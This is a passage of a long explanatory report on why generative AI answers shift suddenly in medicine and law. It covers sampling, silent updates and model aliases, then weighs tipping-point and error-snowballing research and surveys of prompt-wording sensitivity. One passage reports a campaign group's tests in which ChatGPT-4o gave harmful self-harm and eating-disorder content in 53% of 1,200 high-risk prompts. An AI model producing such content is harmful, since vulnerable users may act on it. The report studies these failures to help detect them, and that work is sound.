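# Sudden changes in the output of generative AI: risks in health care and the courts, and how to detect them

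## What a sudden output change is, and how health care and courts come to depend on model output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built on such models. Patients ask them about symptoms and test results, doctors use them to draft notes, lawyers use them for research and briefs, and some judges use them in chambers.

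Most of these people judge a tool by experience, so if its answers were good last week, they expect good answers today. A sudden output change is a marked shift in a model's answers that the user had no reason to expect. For example, the shift is marked if the model first gives a thirty-day limit for an appeal and then gives fourteen days for the same appeal in the same court. Giving the thirty-day limit in different words doesn't count, because the answer is the same for a litigant. A change also doesn't count as sudden if the user had reason to expect it, such as having added a new fact to the question or read that a new version was coming.

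### How a model produces text

The pieces are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far (any instructions, the user's question, and as much of the answer as already exists), the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

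$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A customer-service program handling a refund request has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The example varies the temperature while keeping the scores fixed.

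| Next token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the first line is exp(2.5), about 12.18, divided by the sum of all four exponentials, about 19.13. The last line means that the program denies the refund about once in fifty runs, so a tester who tries the request ten times has more than an 80% chance of never seeing a denial.

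Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to score later tokens, so one unlikely word early in an answer can lead to a different answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 continuations of twenty tokens, too many for anyone to inspect in advance.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software always takes the most likely token instead. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this produces the same choice only if the weights, the input and the numerical conditions are also the same. They add that a commercial service may process a request alongside a different batch of other customers' requests each time, which can shift the scores slightly. When two tokens nearly tie, a slight shift is enough to change which one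 is chosen. Even a repeatable answer can be wrong, since the most likely token isn't always the right one.

### The service around the model

The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and they determine the scores. A hospital or law firm normally uses a service that adds several layers around the weights.

The operator of the service writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each user's message, such as to answer in plain English or not to recommend doses. A retrieval step may search a collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines or case law, and add what it finds to the model's input. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs, screen requests or answers and can block them. A router decides which model or group of servers handles the request. Any of these can change what the user sees while the model's weights stay the same. If someone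 adds a new guideline to the collection overnight, a question the doctor repeats in the morning may reach the model with different text attached.

Customers choose a model by a name that refers to either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that customers can request by its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider may point to a newer snapshot. For example, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. Customers can't reliably tell the two apart by the format of the name, because Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation on. As a result, claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like the older alias but is a fixed snapshot. At OpenAI, "gpt-5.6" is an alias, and requests that use it go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol, according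 to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

An alias can therefore switch to a new snapshot even if the customer changes nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in 2025, said that this usually happened within a week of the snapshot's release, and recommended using specific versions for applications in production.

Requesting a specific model snapshot fixes the weights but not every other part of the system. Anthropic acknowledges that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model identifier stays the same, and that this occasionally alters the model's behaviour. It calls the differences minor but gives no measurement. Whether they are minor for a clinic or a court depends on which answers change.

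### Kinds of change, by what stays fixed

Sometimes a response starts out sound and goes wrong partway, even though the model, the request and the settings stay the same. The tipping point is the step at which the output passes from acceptable to unacceptable content. Neil Johnson, a physicist, has a mathematical theory of these changes. George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026), which summarises the theory, attributes them to the overstretching of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text. Whether or not the theory is correct, a sound opening paragraph does not show that the rest of an answer is sound.

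Output can also change between requests when the model has not changed. Two patients who describe the same symptom in different words may get different answers. A lawyer who sends the same question twice may also get different answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Earlier messages in a chat are part of the input, so a question asked at the start may get a different answer when it is repeated forty messages later.

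The remaining changes happen between two dates. The request is the same in March and in June, but the provider has since moved an alias or altered some layer of the service. The provider may have announced this. A change to the service's behaviour without a public disclosure tied to a version and a date is called a silent update.

Users can find it hard to tell an update from chance variation in the output. If a paralegal gets one answer on Monday and another on Thursday, an update may have changed the answer, or the model may have happened to pick a token that it picks only one time in fifty. A single answer, whether odd or familiar, is weak evidence of whether the service has changed.

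A sudden change is also a different problem from a constant error. Suppose a legal tool always gives the time limit for a certain appeal as fourteen days when the rule allows thirty. The error is serious, but once somebody finds it, they can fix it or warn every user. Now suppose the tool gives thirty days when the firm tests it in spring and fourteen in autumn. The spring test was accurate but no longer applies, because a test result holds only for a particular combination of weights, system prompt, filters, documents and settings, and at least one of these has changed. If none of them has changed and the answer varies by chance, the test could only estimate how often the tool gets the answer right, and a single test is a very small sample.

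The change may be for the better. Providers mostly replace models because the new ones do better on the providers' tests, but a new model can still do worse on some tasks. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum quotes a 2023 statement in which the company said that most measures had improved, that some tasks might have got worse, and that customers could therefore stay on the old version. Suppose the old version answers 90 of a hundred test questions correctly and the new one answers 94, having fixed seven errors and introduced three. The new version is better overall but worse for a clinic whose daily work includes one of the three questions it now gets wrong, and the clinic won't learn this from the total score.

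### Who uses the output, and for what

OpenAI says that, by its own count, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (KIOS, 2026), an NPR story. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, independently polled 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

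KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults used chatbots for this purpose over a whole year. Most of them wanted a quick answer, but nearly one in five named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and a similar share named the lack of a regular provider. For some of these people, the chatbot may be the only adviser they consult. Among monthly users, 69% trust themselves to tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use one occasionally or never.

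OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Anthropic has similar features for some users of Claude. According to AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice*, the companies describe these as tools for explaining complicated test results, preparing for a doctor's visit and finding trends in records. Both companies say that people should not use them for diagnosis. In July, OpenAI opened a dedicated health space inside ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

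The fullest recent source on doctors' use of AI is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which had 1,692 respondents in January and February. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their work, up from 48% in 2024. Its higher figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%) and chart summaries (28%). Fewer used AI to draft replies to patients' messages (19%) or help with diagnosis (17%). Some of this may not be language-model output, but most of these tasks consist of producing text, and much of that text goes into a patient's record or to the patient. Of the respondents,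 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and monitor it over time.

Survey estimates of AI use among lawyers range from about half to more than nine in ten. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) covers an autumn 2025 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company. In that survey, 69% used general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% a year before, and 28% used generative AI every day. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports 94% adoption among 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom. Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026) reports regular use by only about half of that class.

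Some of this spread comes from the questions, since "regularly" is a stricter test than "at all". Some also comes from who ran the surveys and who answered them. 8am and LexisNexis both sell software to lawyers, and 83% of 8am's respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. Large firms use AI too. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) used legal-specific AI tools in 2025. The safe reading is that a majority of lawyers in these markets use the tools and that the exact percentage doesn't matter much.

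Among legal users of generative AI in Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 80% used it for legal research, 74% for reviewing documents and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. Model output can therefore enter a case at several points before anyone files anything. In the 8am survey, only 9% of respondents reported a written AI policy that their firm actively enforces.

Of the groups surveyed, judges have the best sample but a rather low response rate. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of 502 US federal judges, chosen at random within each type of court, which received 112 replies in December 2025. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used legal research products more than general chatbots. Legal research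 was the main use, at 30% for judges and about 40% for others in their chambers. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those keener on AI may well be over-represented, so 60% is probably a high estimate.

The National Center for State Courts has also questioned judges, but it chose early adopters, all of whom use generative AI, so its results don't show how common that use is among judges in general. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that these judges use it mainly for administrative work, and that some also use it to summarize long filings or draft written work. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) also lists jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March that he had used an AI tool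 during a hearing to look into a point that had just come up.

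## Changes in the middle of a response

Researchers have proposed two detailed explanations for why an answer that starts out sound can go wrong partway. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, at George Washington University, attribute the change to the way a model averages its text so far, and give a formula for when it happens. Kushal Chakrabarti, of the San Francisco company Obviously Wrong, attributes it to one unsupported token that the model picks and then builds on. Neither explanation yet has direct evidence from inside a leading commercial model answering medical or legal questions.

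### How sound text can lead to unsound text

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers for each token. The model compares two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The total, called the dot product, is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. For (0.4, −0.3) and (0.8, 0), the dot product is 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0, or 0.32.

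A unit called an attention head uses these dot products to compare the latest token with every token so far, including itself. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to average all the vectors. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, compare this average, called the context vector, to a compass needle. In their simplified model, which has a single head, the next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector.

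Their theory sorts text into a few kinds of content, each with its own vector, so one letter can stand for a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. In the notation of their later papers, A is neutral content such as the facts in a user's question, B is sound content, D is unsound content and C is anything else. Suppose the prompt is a single A, and A has a larger dot product with B than with D. The model adds B to the text, which moves the average towards B. Every further B would seem to make the answer safer.

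The opposite happens if training has left B with a larger dot product with D than with itself. Text made up only of B would then lead to D. At first the prompt keeps the answer on B, but each new B reduces the prompt's share of the average, and at some point D scores higher. In the theory, this is overstretched attention. An example in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) runs A, B, B, B, and then D from there on. The prompt contained nothing unsound and chance played no part, so how long the answer would stay sound was fixed before it began.

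### The formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the number of B items that come before the first D:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,\exp(P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}})}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,\exp(B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}})}$$

The result rounds up to the next whole number and can't go below zero.

The sum runs over all items in the conversation so far, and $P_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th item. The difference $P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D$ measures how much more that item favours sound content than unsound content, and is negative if the item favours unsound content. The exponential is the item's attention weight. It contains B because the head compares every item with the latest one, which is a B once the sound run has begun. The factor that makes the weights add up to one cancels out of the fraction.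 The numerator therefore measures how strongly the whole prompt favours sound content.

The denominator is the push towards D from one additional B, so the fraction gives the number of B items needed to use up the prompt's push. $T_{\text{eff}}$ controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best-matching items. It comes from the model's design and would be 8 in GPT-2, the square root of the 64 numbers that each head works with. Users can't set it, and it is different from the temperature that controls the random choice of tokens.

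If the numerator is negative, the answer is unsound from the start. If the numerator and denominator are both positive, the answer starts sound and tips later. If the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, each B makes the next B more secure, so the answer never tips.

A late tip also requires the vector D to be longer than B. If the two had the same length, $B\cdot D$ could never be larger than $B\cdot B$. Johnson and Huo therefore keep the vectors' original lengths. They report that the differences typically shrink by a factor of ten to a hundred when they compare only directions.

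The formula is exact for the single head, but a commercial model has many heads in each of many layers, along with other components that change the vectors between them. Johnson and Huo treat all of this as one "effective" head. Experiments are needed to test whether that works.

### A legal example, step by step

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, apply the single-head model to a legal brief. Johnson and Huo are among the co-authors. The example follows *Mata v. Avianca*, the case in which lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer gives the program the facts of an injury on a flight, asks it to argue an unsettled point about the time limit, asks for supporting cases, and adds the date of the complaint. With C standing for the unsettled question, the prompt is ACCA. The vectors are:

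- A, neutral facts: (0.4, −0.3)
- B, correct legal analysis: (0.8, 0)
- C, the unsettled question: (−0.2, −0.2)
- D, fabricated law: (0.9, 0.5)

In the first step, with $T_{\text{eff}}$ set to 1, the latest item is A, whose dot product is 0.25 with itself and −0.02 with C. The exponentials of these are 1.284 and 0.980, so each A gets 28.4% of the attention and each C gets 21.6%. The weighted average is (0.140, −0.257). Its dot product is 0.133 with A and 0.112 with B, so the model emits A, which in the example means restating a fact.

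| Text so far | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | 0.1331 | 0.1122 | −0.0021 | A |
| ACCA, A | 0.1589 | 0.1581 | 0.0447 | A |
| ACCA, AA | 0.1754 | 0.1874 | 0.0746 | B |
| ACCA, AA, BBBBB | 0.2622 | 0.4528 | 0.4496 | B |
| ACCA, AA, BBBBBB | 0.2681 | 0.4719 | 0.4772 | D |

Restrepo and colleagues report the scores that determine the first three steps and the last. The other figures, including the whole row with five B items, can be calculated from the same vectors.

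The model outputs two A, then six B, then D. The formula also gives six B. Each A adds 0.1515 to the numerator and each C adds 0.1023, so the four A and two C in the text before the first B add up to 0.8105. Dividing this by the denominator, 0.1517, gives 5.34, which rounds up to six.

At the last step, D's score is only 0.0054 higher than B's. The model still picks D because, in this example, it always takes the highest score. At a temperature of 1, the softmax would give B a probability of 29.5% and D 29.7%, so there would be no noticeable sudden switch. Johnson and Huo accept that a higher temperature broadens the transition. Scores in a full model can be much further apart, so the near-tie may just reflect the small numbers in the example.

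Restrepo and colleagues call the unsettled question "the primary destabilizing element". They argue that it draws the output towards fabrication, and that these tools are therefore most likely to fail where lawyers most need help. In their own example, however, the unsettled question delays the fabrication. Removing both C while keeping the four A lowers the result of the formula from 5.34 to 3.99, and the tip comes after four B instead of six. This calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only the formula and their vectors.

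This is because C has a dot product of −0.16 with B and −0.28 with D, so it points away from both, but further away from D. If removing C also meant that the program didn't restate the facts twice, there would be only two A to count, and the tip would come even earlier. With the prompt AA, the model goes straight to B, the formula gives just under 2, and D appears after two sound items.

Johnson and Huo's papers are consistent with this check. In February 2026, they used the same vectors and prompt, and presented this C as content that delays the tip. To bring the tip forward, they reversed its signs to (0.2, 0.2), and the run of sound items shrank to a single B. In one of the 2025 papers, they placed C at right angles to both B and D, where it has no effect. The simplified formula in the legal paper's appendix also assumes that C is at right angles to B and D, but the C in the example isn't.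 With four A, the formula would therefore predict four sound items, while the step-by-step arithmetic gives six.

Unsettled questions may still be risky to ask, since a model may well fabricate more where its training text contains few real cases. We can't tell from the example whether it does, because Restrepo and colleagues chose the vectors and did not measure them in a model. Changing the first number of D from 0.9 to 0.85 is enough to double the sound run to twelve items, and at 0.8 the answer never tips. The researchers also added the legal sentences that accompany the letters in the paper, including an invented case from *Mata*, as illustrations, because the single-head model emits only letters. The example shows that this kind of arithmetic can produce a late tip, but not that it produced the false citations in *Mata*.

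### Tests on real models

In February, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters. The prompts were "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", with a question about the capital of France as a control.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote six sound phrases and six unsound ones, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They ran the phrases through the model and averaged the vectors in its next-to-last layer to get B and D. Then they let the model add one token to the prompt, measured the vector of the lengthened text, and used the formula to predict whether the answer would tip at once or later. To test the predictions, they let each model write 300 tokens at a temperature of zero. As a separate check, Claude and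 a human reader labelled all 704 resulting sentences as sound or unsound and agreed on every one.

Excluding the control, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and counted 19 correct timing classes out of 21. A timing class is only "immediate" or "delayed", not the exact number of sentences before the tip.

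These scores look less impressive given that always guessing an immediate tip would have got 13 of the 18 cases right. Johnson and Huo point this out, but their significance tests compare the formula with a coin toss. A guesser who is right 72% of the time would get 16 or more of 18 cases right by luck in about 9% of attempts. Even that figure treats the cases as 18 independent trials, although they came from six related models answering the same three questions.

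The baseline also shows that little of the test concerns changes in the middle of a response. Thirteen of the 18 answers went wrong immediately, so only five could provide evidence about answers that start well and then go wrong.

The way the papers score immediate tips is also a problem. The method predicts an immediate tip if the prompt plus one generated token has a dot product with D at least as large as its dot product with B. At the token level, it records a tip by making the same comparison on the same text, so the prediction and the record agree almost automatically. The sentence labels are a better check because they depend on what the text means, but they cover only the six smaller models.

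Both disagreements between the sentence labels and the token measure involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector lies near D although the sentence is true. This would be a serious weakness in medicine and law, where the correct answer may be that a patient should not take a drug or that a deadline does not apply. The choice of phrases also adds uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases, the range of plausible values included zero for many combinations of model and prompt, so the data didn't show which side those prompts favoured. They rely instead on the direction being the same across models.

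#### From one head to a full model

Huo and Johnson (2026) tried to show that the same mechanism operates in deeper models. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, they concede the "massive over-simplifications" of their single-head version and derive a tipping condition for any number of layers. In their calculation, each layer adds another share of the prompt to every later position, so the prompt keeps its influence longer and the output tips later. This delay levels off after the first few layers. They also stripped GPT-2 down to its attention heads and found that its output still tipped into repetition.

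In May, Johnson and Huo built 50 versions of a complete transformer block, the unit that large models stack into layers. All 50 tipped, 40 of them at the fifth step, one later than the single-head formula predicts. This is weaker support than it may appear, because the attention weights in those blocks were the simple model's settings plus a little random noise, so the blocks were likely to behave like the simple model. Trained weights could differ much more from those settings.

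In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, Johnson and Huo (2026) gave Pythia-12B a prompt about the flat Earth and tracked whether the text so far was closer to B or to D at each of the model's 36 layers. The balance slightly favoured the true answer in the first few layers, then swung to the false one and grew to 405 times its early size. For the control question about the capital of France, it grew only 25 times. They report growth of up to 617 times in other open models. Some growth would occur for any prompt if the vectors got longer from layer to layer, so the contrast with the control is more informative than the size of the figure. They also acknowledge that their theory is simplified and can't capture every detail, comparing it to a paper plane.

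Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, generated 12,000 continuations from 11 models and sorted them by how much their sentences repeated. At low temperatures, most of the text was repetitive. Each model began producing mostly varied text at a temperature between 0.425 and 0.562. The largest model the researchers have examined is Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

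The researchers used one set of runs of the Llama model to find a direction among its internal vectors that separated repetitive text from varied text. On 140 other runs with the same prompt, a run's average position along that direction predicted how repetitive its text was, with a rank correlation of 0.933 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Some of this correlation came from the different temperatures, and it fell to 0.565 once they removed that effect. Shifting the model's internal vectors along the direction while it wrote also made the text more repetitive, which is evidence of cause. Unlike the timing tests, this experiment used separate runs for training and testing.

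Repetition isn't the same as error, because an answer can repeat a correct sentence, and a varied, fluent brief with one false citation would count as a success on this measure. The experiment does show that a low temperature doesn't prevent every failure partway through an answer, since the repetitive runs were most common at low settings.

#### Leading commercial models

For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo rely on other people's tests. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT-4o high-risk prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses. Johnson and Huo match features of these results to parts of their formula. For example, the rate of harmful responses varied by topic, as it would if the vectors differed by topic. The same prompt also produced harmful content only some of the time,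 as would happen near a boundary.

They argue that each of these features follows from a distinct part of the formula and is not a general property of language models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company doesn't release the vectors. Uneven safety training could also make harm rates vary by topic, and random sampling could make answers vary between runs. The group's study of violent prompts across ten chatbots has the same limitation. Another test in the May paper uses logged conversations and concerns changes from one reply to the next.

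Commercial assistants also differ from the tested GPT-2 models in being trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Johnson and Huo accept that such training could in principle move B and D so far apart that a sound answer never tips, though they expect that new topics or hostile prompts could bring the problem back. The risk for, say, advice on drug doses in a current model therefore depends on whether $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$, which none of their experiments measures.

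So far, they have only proposed medical and legal versions. B would come from clinical guidelines or codified case law, and D from documented misdiagnoses or the records of sanctioned lawyers. A program could then use the formula to give live warnings. In the timing tests, the question closest to medicine was one about vaccines, and it was put to models that nobody would now use for health advice.

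All of the tests above come from the group that devised the theory. Johnson also co-founded d-AI-ta Consulting, which advises on the use of AI and employs a co-author of the legal paper, although he and Huo describe the firm's work as not directly related to their February study. Huo and Johnson cite a 2026 physics analysis of GPT-2 by Bhattacharjee and Lee as independent work that takes up their approach. That analysis is relevant to the physics but can't establish how a current assistant answers a patient.

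### Errors that build on an earlier error

The rival account is that after a model generates one unsupported token, it may continue with text that fits the mistake, because that token is now part of its input. Muru Zhang and colleagues named this "hallucination snowballing" in 2024. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) set out to measure it within single answers.

His method compares a model with a stronger one, which he calls the oracle. For each possible next token $x$, he takes the log probability that the model gives it and subtracts the one that the oracle gives it:

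$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

The average of the squared disagreement then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part comes from the average disagreement, which Chakrabarti calls bias. The second is the spread of the disagreement across the candidate tokens, which he calls risk.

In an invented example, a model is about to state the time limit for an appeal. It gives "thirty" a probability of 60% and "fourteen" 40%, while the oracle gives them 99% and 1%. The disagreement is −0.50 for "thirty" and 3.69 for "fourteen". The average, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is 1.18, so the bias part is 1.38. The risk part is 4.21, which means that most of the danger comes from which token the model happens to draw. Drawing "thirty" does no harm, but drawing "fourteen" puts the wrong limit in the text, and the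 model may go on to calculate a filing date from it.

Chakrabarti describes three states that a model moves between as it writes. In the grounded state, it agrees closely with the oracle. In the diverged state, the average disagreement, the risk and the model's uncertainty are all high. In the precarious state, which lies between them, the model's uncertainty and average disagreement are low, but the risk remains high.

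In his measurements, bias, risk and uncertainty all jumped at the first unsupported claim. Uncertainty then fell by half within one token, while bias and risk took three to five tokens to fall by half. A model can therefore sound confident again, and be measured as confident, almost immediately after a mistake, while the conditions for another mistake persist.

He tested this on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using biographies and other long factual answers, and had Claude check the claims by web search. In a comparison of Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was too. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. As the models grew, the chance of an unsupported claim fell to 29% after a supported one, which at 1.71 times as likely means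 about half after an unsupported one.

Hard topics could explain part of this pattern, since a model that knows little about a person will get many facts about them wrong. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. This check reduces the influence of topic difficulty but doesn't remove it, because one answer can still move from an easy subject to a hard one.

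The title of his paper needs careful reading. Larger models got worse by a bigger proportion over the course of an answer, but they started from a much better position. On one set of questions, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start, compared with 11% of the largest's. By the end, the smallest model's rate had risen by about 14% of its starting value, to roughly 72%, and the largest's by about 153%, to roughly 28%. The larger model was still far more accurate at the end, but its opening was a more misleading guide to what came later.

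The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Chakrabarti waited until an answer contained an unsupported claim, then adjusted the model's probabilities at the steps where its disagreement with the oracle was greatest. He reduced the spread of the disagreement but kept the average the same, to separate the effect of risk from that of a general lack of knowledge. The rest of the answer then contained 35% to 74% fewer unsupported claims, across six models from three families. Adjusting the probabilities only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

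The method needs a stronger model, the oracle, running alongside the first, so Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling on what a practical correction could achieve. The adjustment also depends on how the oracle rates each candidate token, which may let in some of its knowledge even with the average held constant. He makes no clinical or legal claims, and he ran the models without the step-by-step reasoning that many current assistants use before answering.

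The two accounts disagree most clearly about what causes the first error. Johnson and Huo argue that sound text, as it accumulates, weakens the prompt's influence until the output becomes unsound. Chakrabarti argues that the first error occurs when the model samples a bad token, and that unsound text then leads to more unsound text. The two explanations could apply to different answers, and Johnson and Huo also expect unsound content to reinforce itself once it appears.

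Repeated runs could help to tell the two explanations apart. If the prompt fixes the tipping point, the same question should go wrong at about the same place each time at a low temperature, and adding more correct text before that place should bring the error closer. If a chance draw starts the error, its position should vary between runs, and deleting the first error should improve the rest of the answer. Chakrabarti's intervention is close to the second test, although it leaves the first error in place. Johnson and Huo did not run the first test on long factual answers.

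Chakrabarti's results are more directly useful to someone reading a medical summary or a draft brief. If one claim turns out to be false, the claims just after it deserve the closest check, however confident they sound. A correct claim is less reassuring about the next one than it seems, because in his tests even the better models followed a supported claim with an unsupported one more than a quarter of the time.

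## Changes caused by wording, chance and earlier conversation

An answer can be sound throughout and still contradict the one the same model gave someone else a minute earlier. The difference can come from the wording of the question, chance or earlier messages in the chat.

### Small changes in wording

Much medical and legal advice requires a choice between categories, such as hospital or home, covered or not covered. When a case is close to the boundary between two categories, a small change in a model's scores can switch its answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% and "no" a probability of 48%. By the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, the gap between the two raw scores is only 0.08. If a different wording moves the gap by 0.1 towards "no", the probability of "yes" falls to 49.5% and "no" becomes the more likely answer. If "yes" had started at 95%, the same shift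 would have lowered it only to 94.5%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five runs of Jev, a program that estimates the probability that an answer meets a marking criterion, on the same chemistry answers. Its verdict changed at least once on about 3% of the items, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The test didn't vary the wording, and it involved marking rather than clinical advice. But any small disturbance should also cause most of its changes when the probability is near 0.5.

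#### Medical questions

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, took 1,954 cases from patients' online posts, cancer summaries and other clinical vignettes, and produced 6,232 versions of them. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers asked each model three times and took the majority answer to reduce the effect of chance. Ten physicians judged 2,454 of the versions, and none saw two versions of the same case.

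On the original versions, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With a colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original versions but never lost more than 3.6 points, so a model's accuracy on the original wording was a poor predictor of how much it would fall when the wording changed.

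GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have altered a medically relevant detail along with the tone. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The average loss was then 1.3 points for MedGemma, about 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. The results still show that the models lost accuracy in cases where the physicians saw no reason to change the decision.

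These figures measure lost accuracy, not how many answers flipped. Since each decision is yes or no, a loss of 14.2 points means that at least 14.2% of the answers flipped. The share is higher if some answers flipped from wrong to right, because those offset part of the loss. The models tended to recommend more care than the patient needed, and rewriting often made this worse, so a typical flip would send someone to a clinic unnecessarily. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

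Typing errors seem to matter less than tone. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites a 2024 test called RAmBLA, in which GPT-4 kept its score of 0.84 on clinical questions after testers altered three characters. In another test that Alkaeed cites, GPT-4 lost 2% to 3% of its accuracy when researchers shuffled the answer options. In Alkaeed's own experiments, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models mostly coped with swapped words but often failed when the sentence order changed or the context was misleading. Misspelt drug names may be an exception, since Alkaeed also cites work linking them to prescribing mistakes. All of this evidence concerns old models.

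#### Legal questions

Some lawyers and judges have proposed asking language models what a word in a contract or statute ordinarily means. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, did this with "landscaping" in an insurance case. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether rewording a question changes the answer. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance claims and asked about each claim in nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the options to "no or yes", asked whether he was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed that he was covered.

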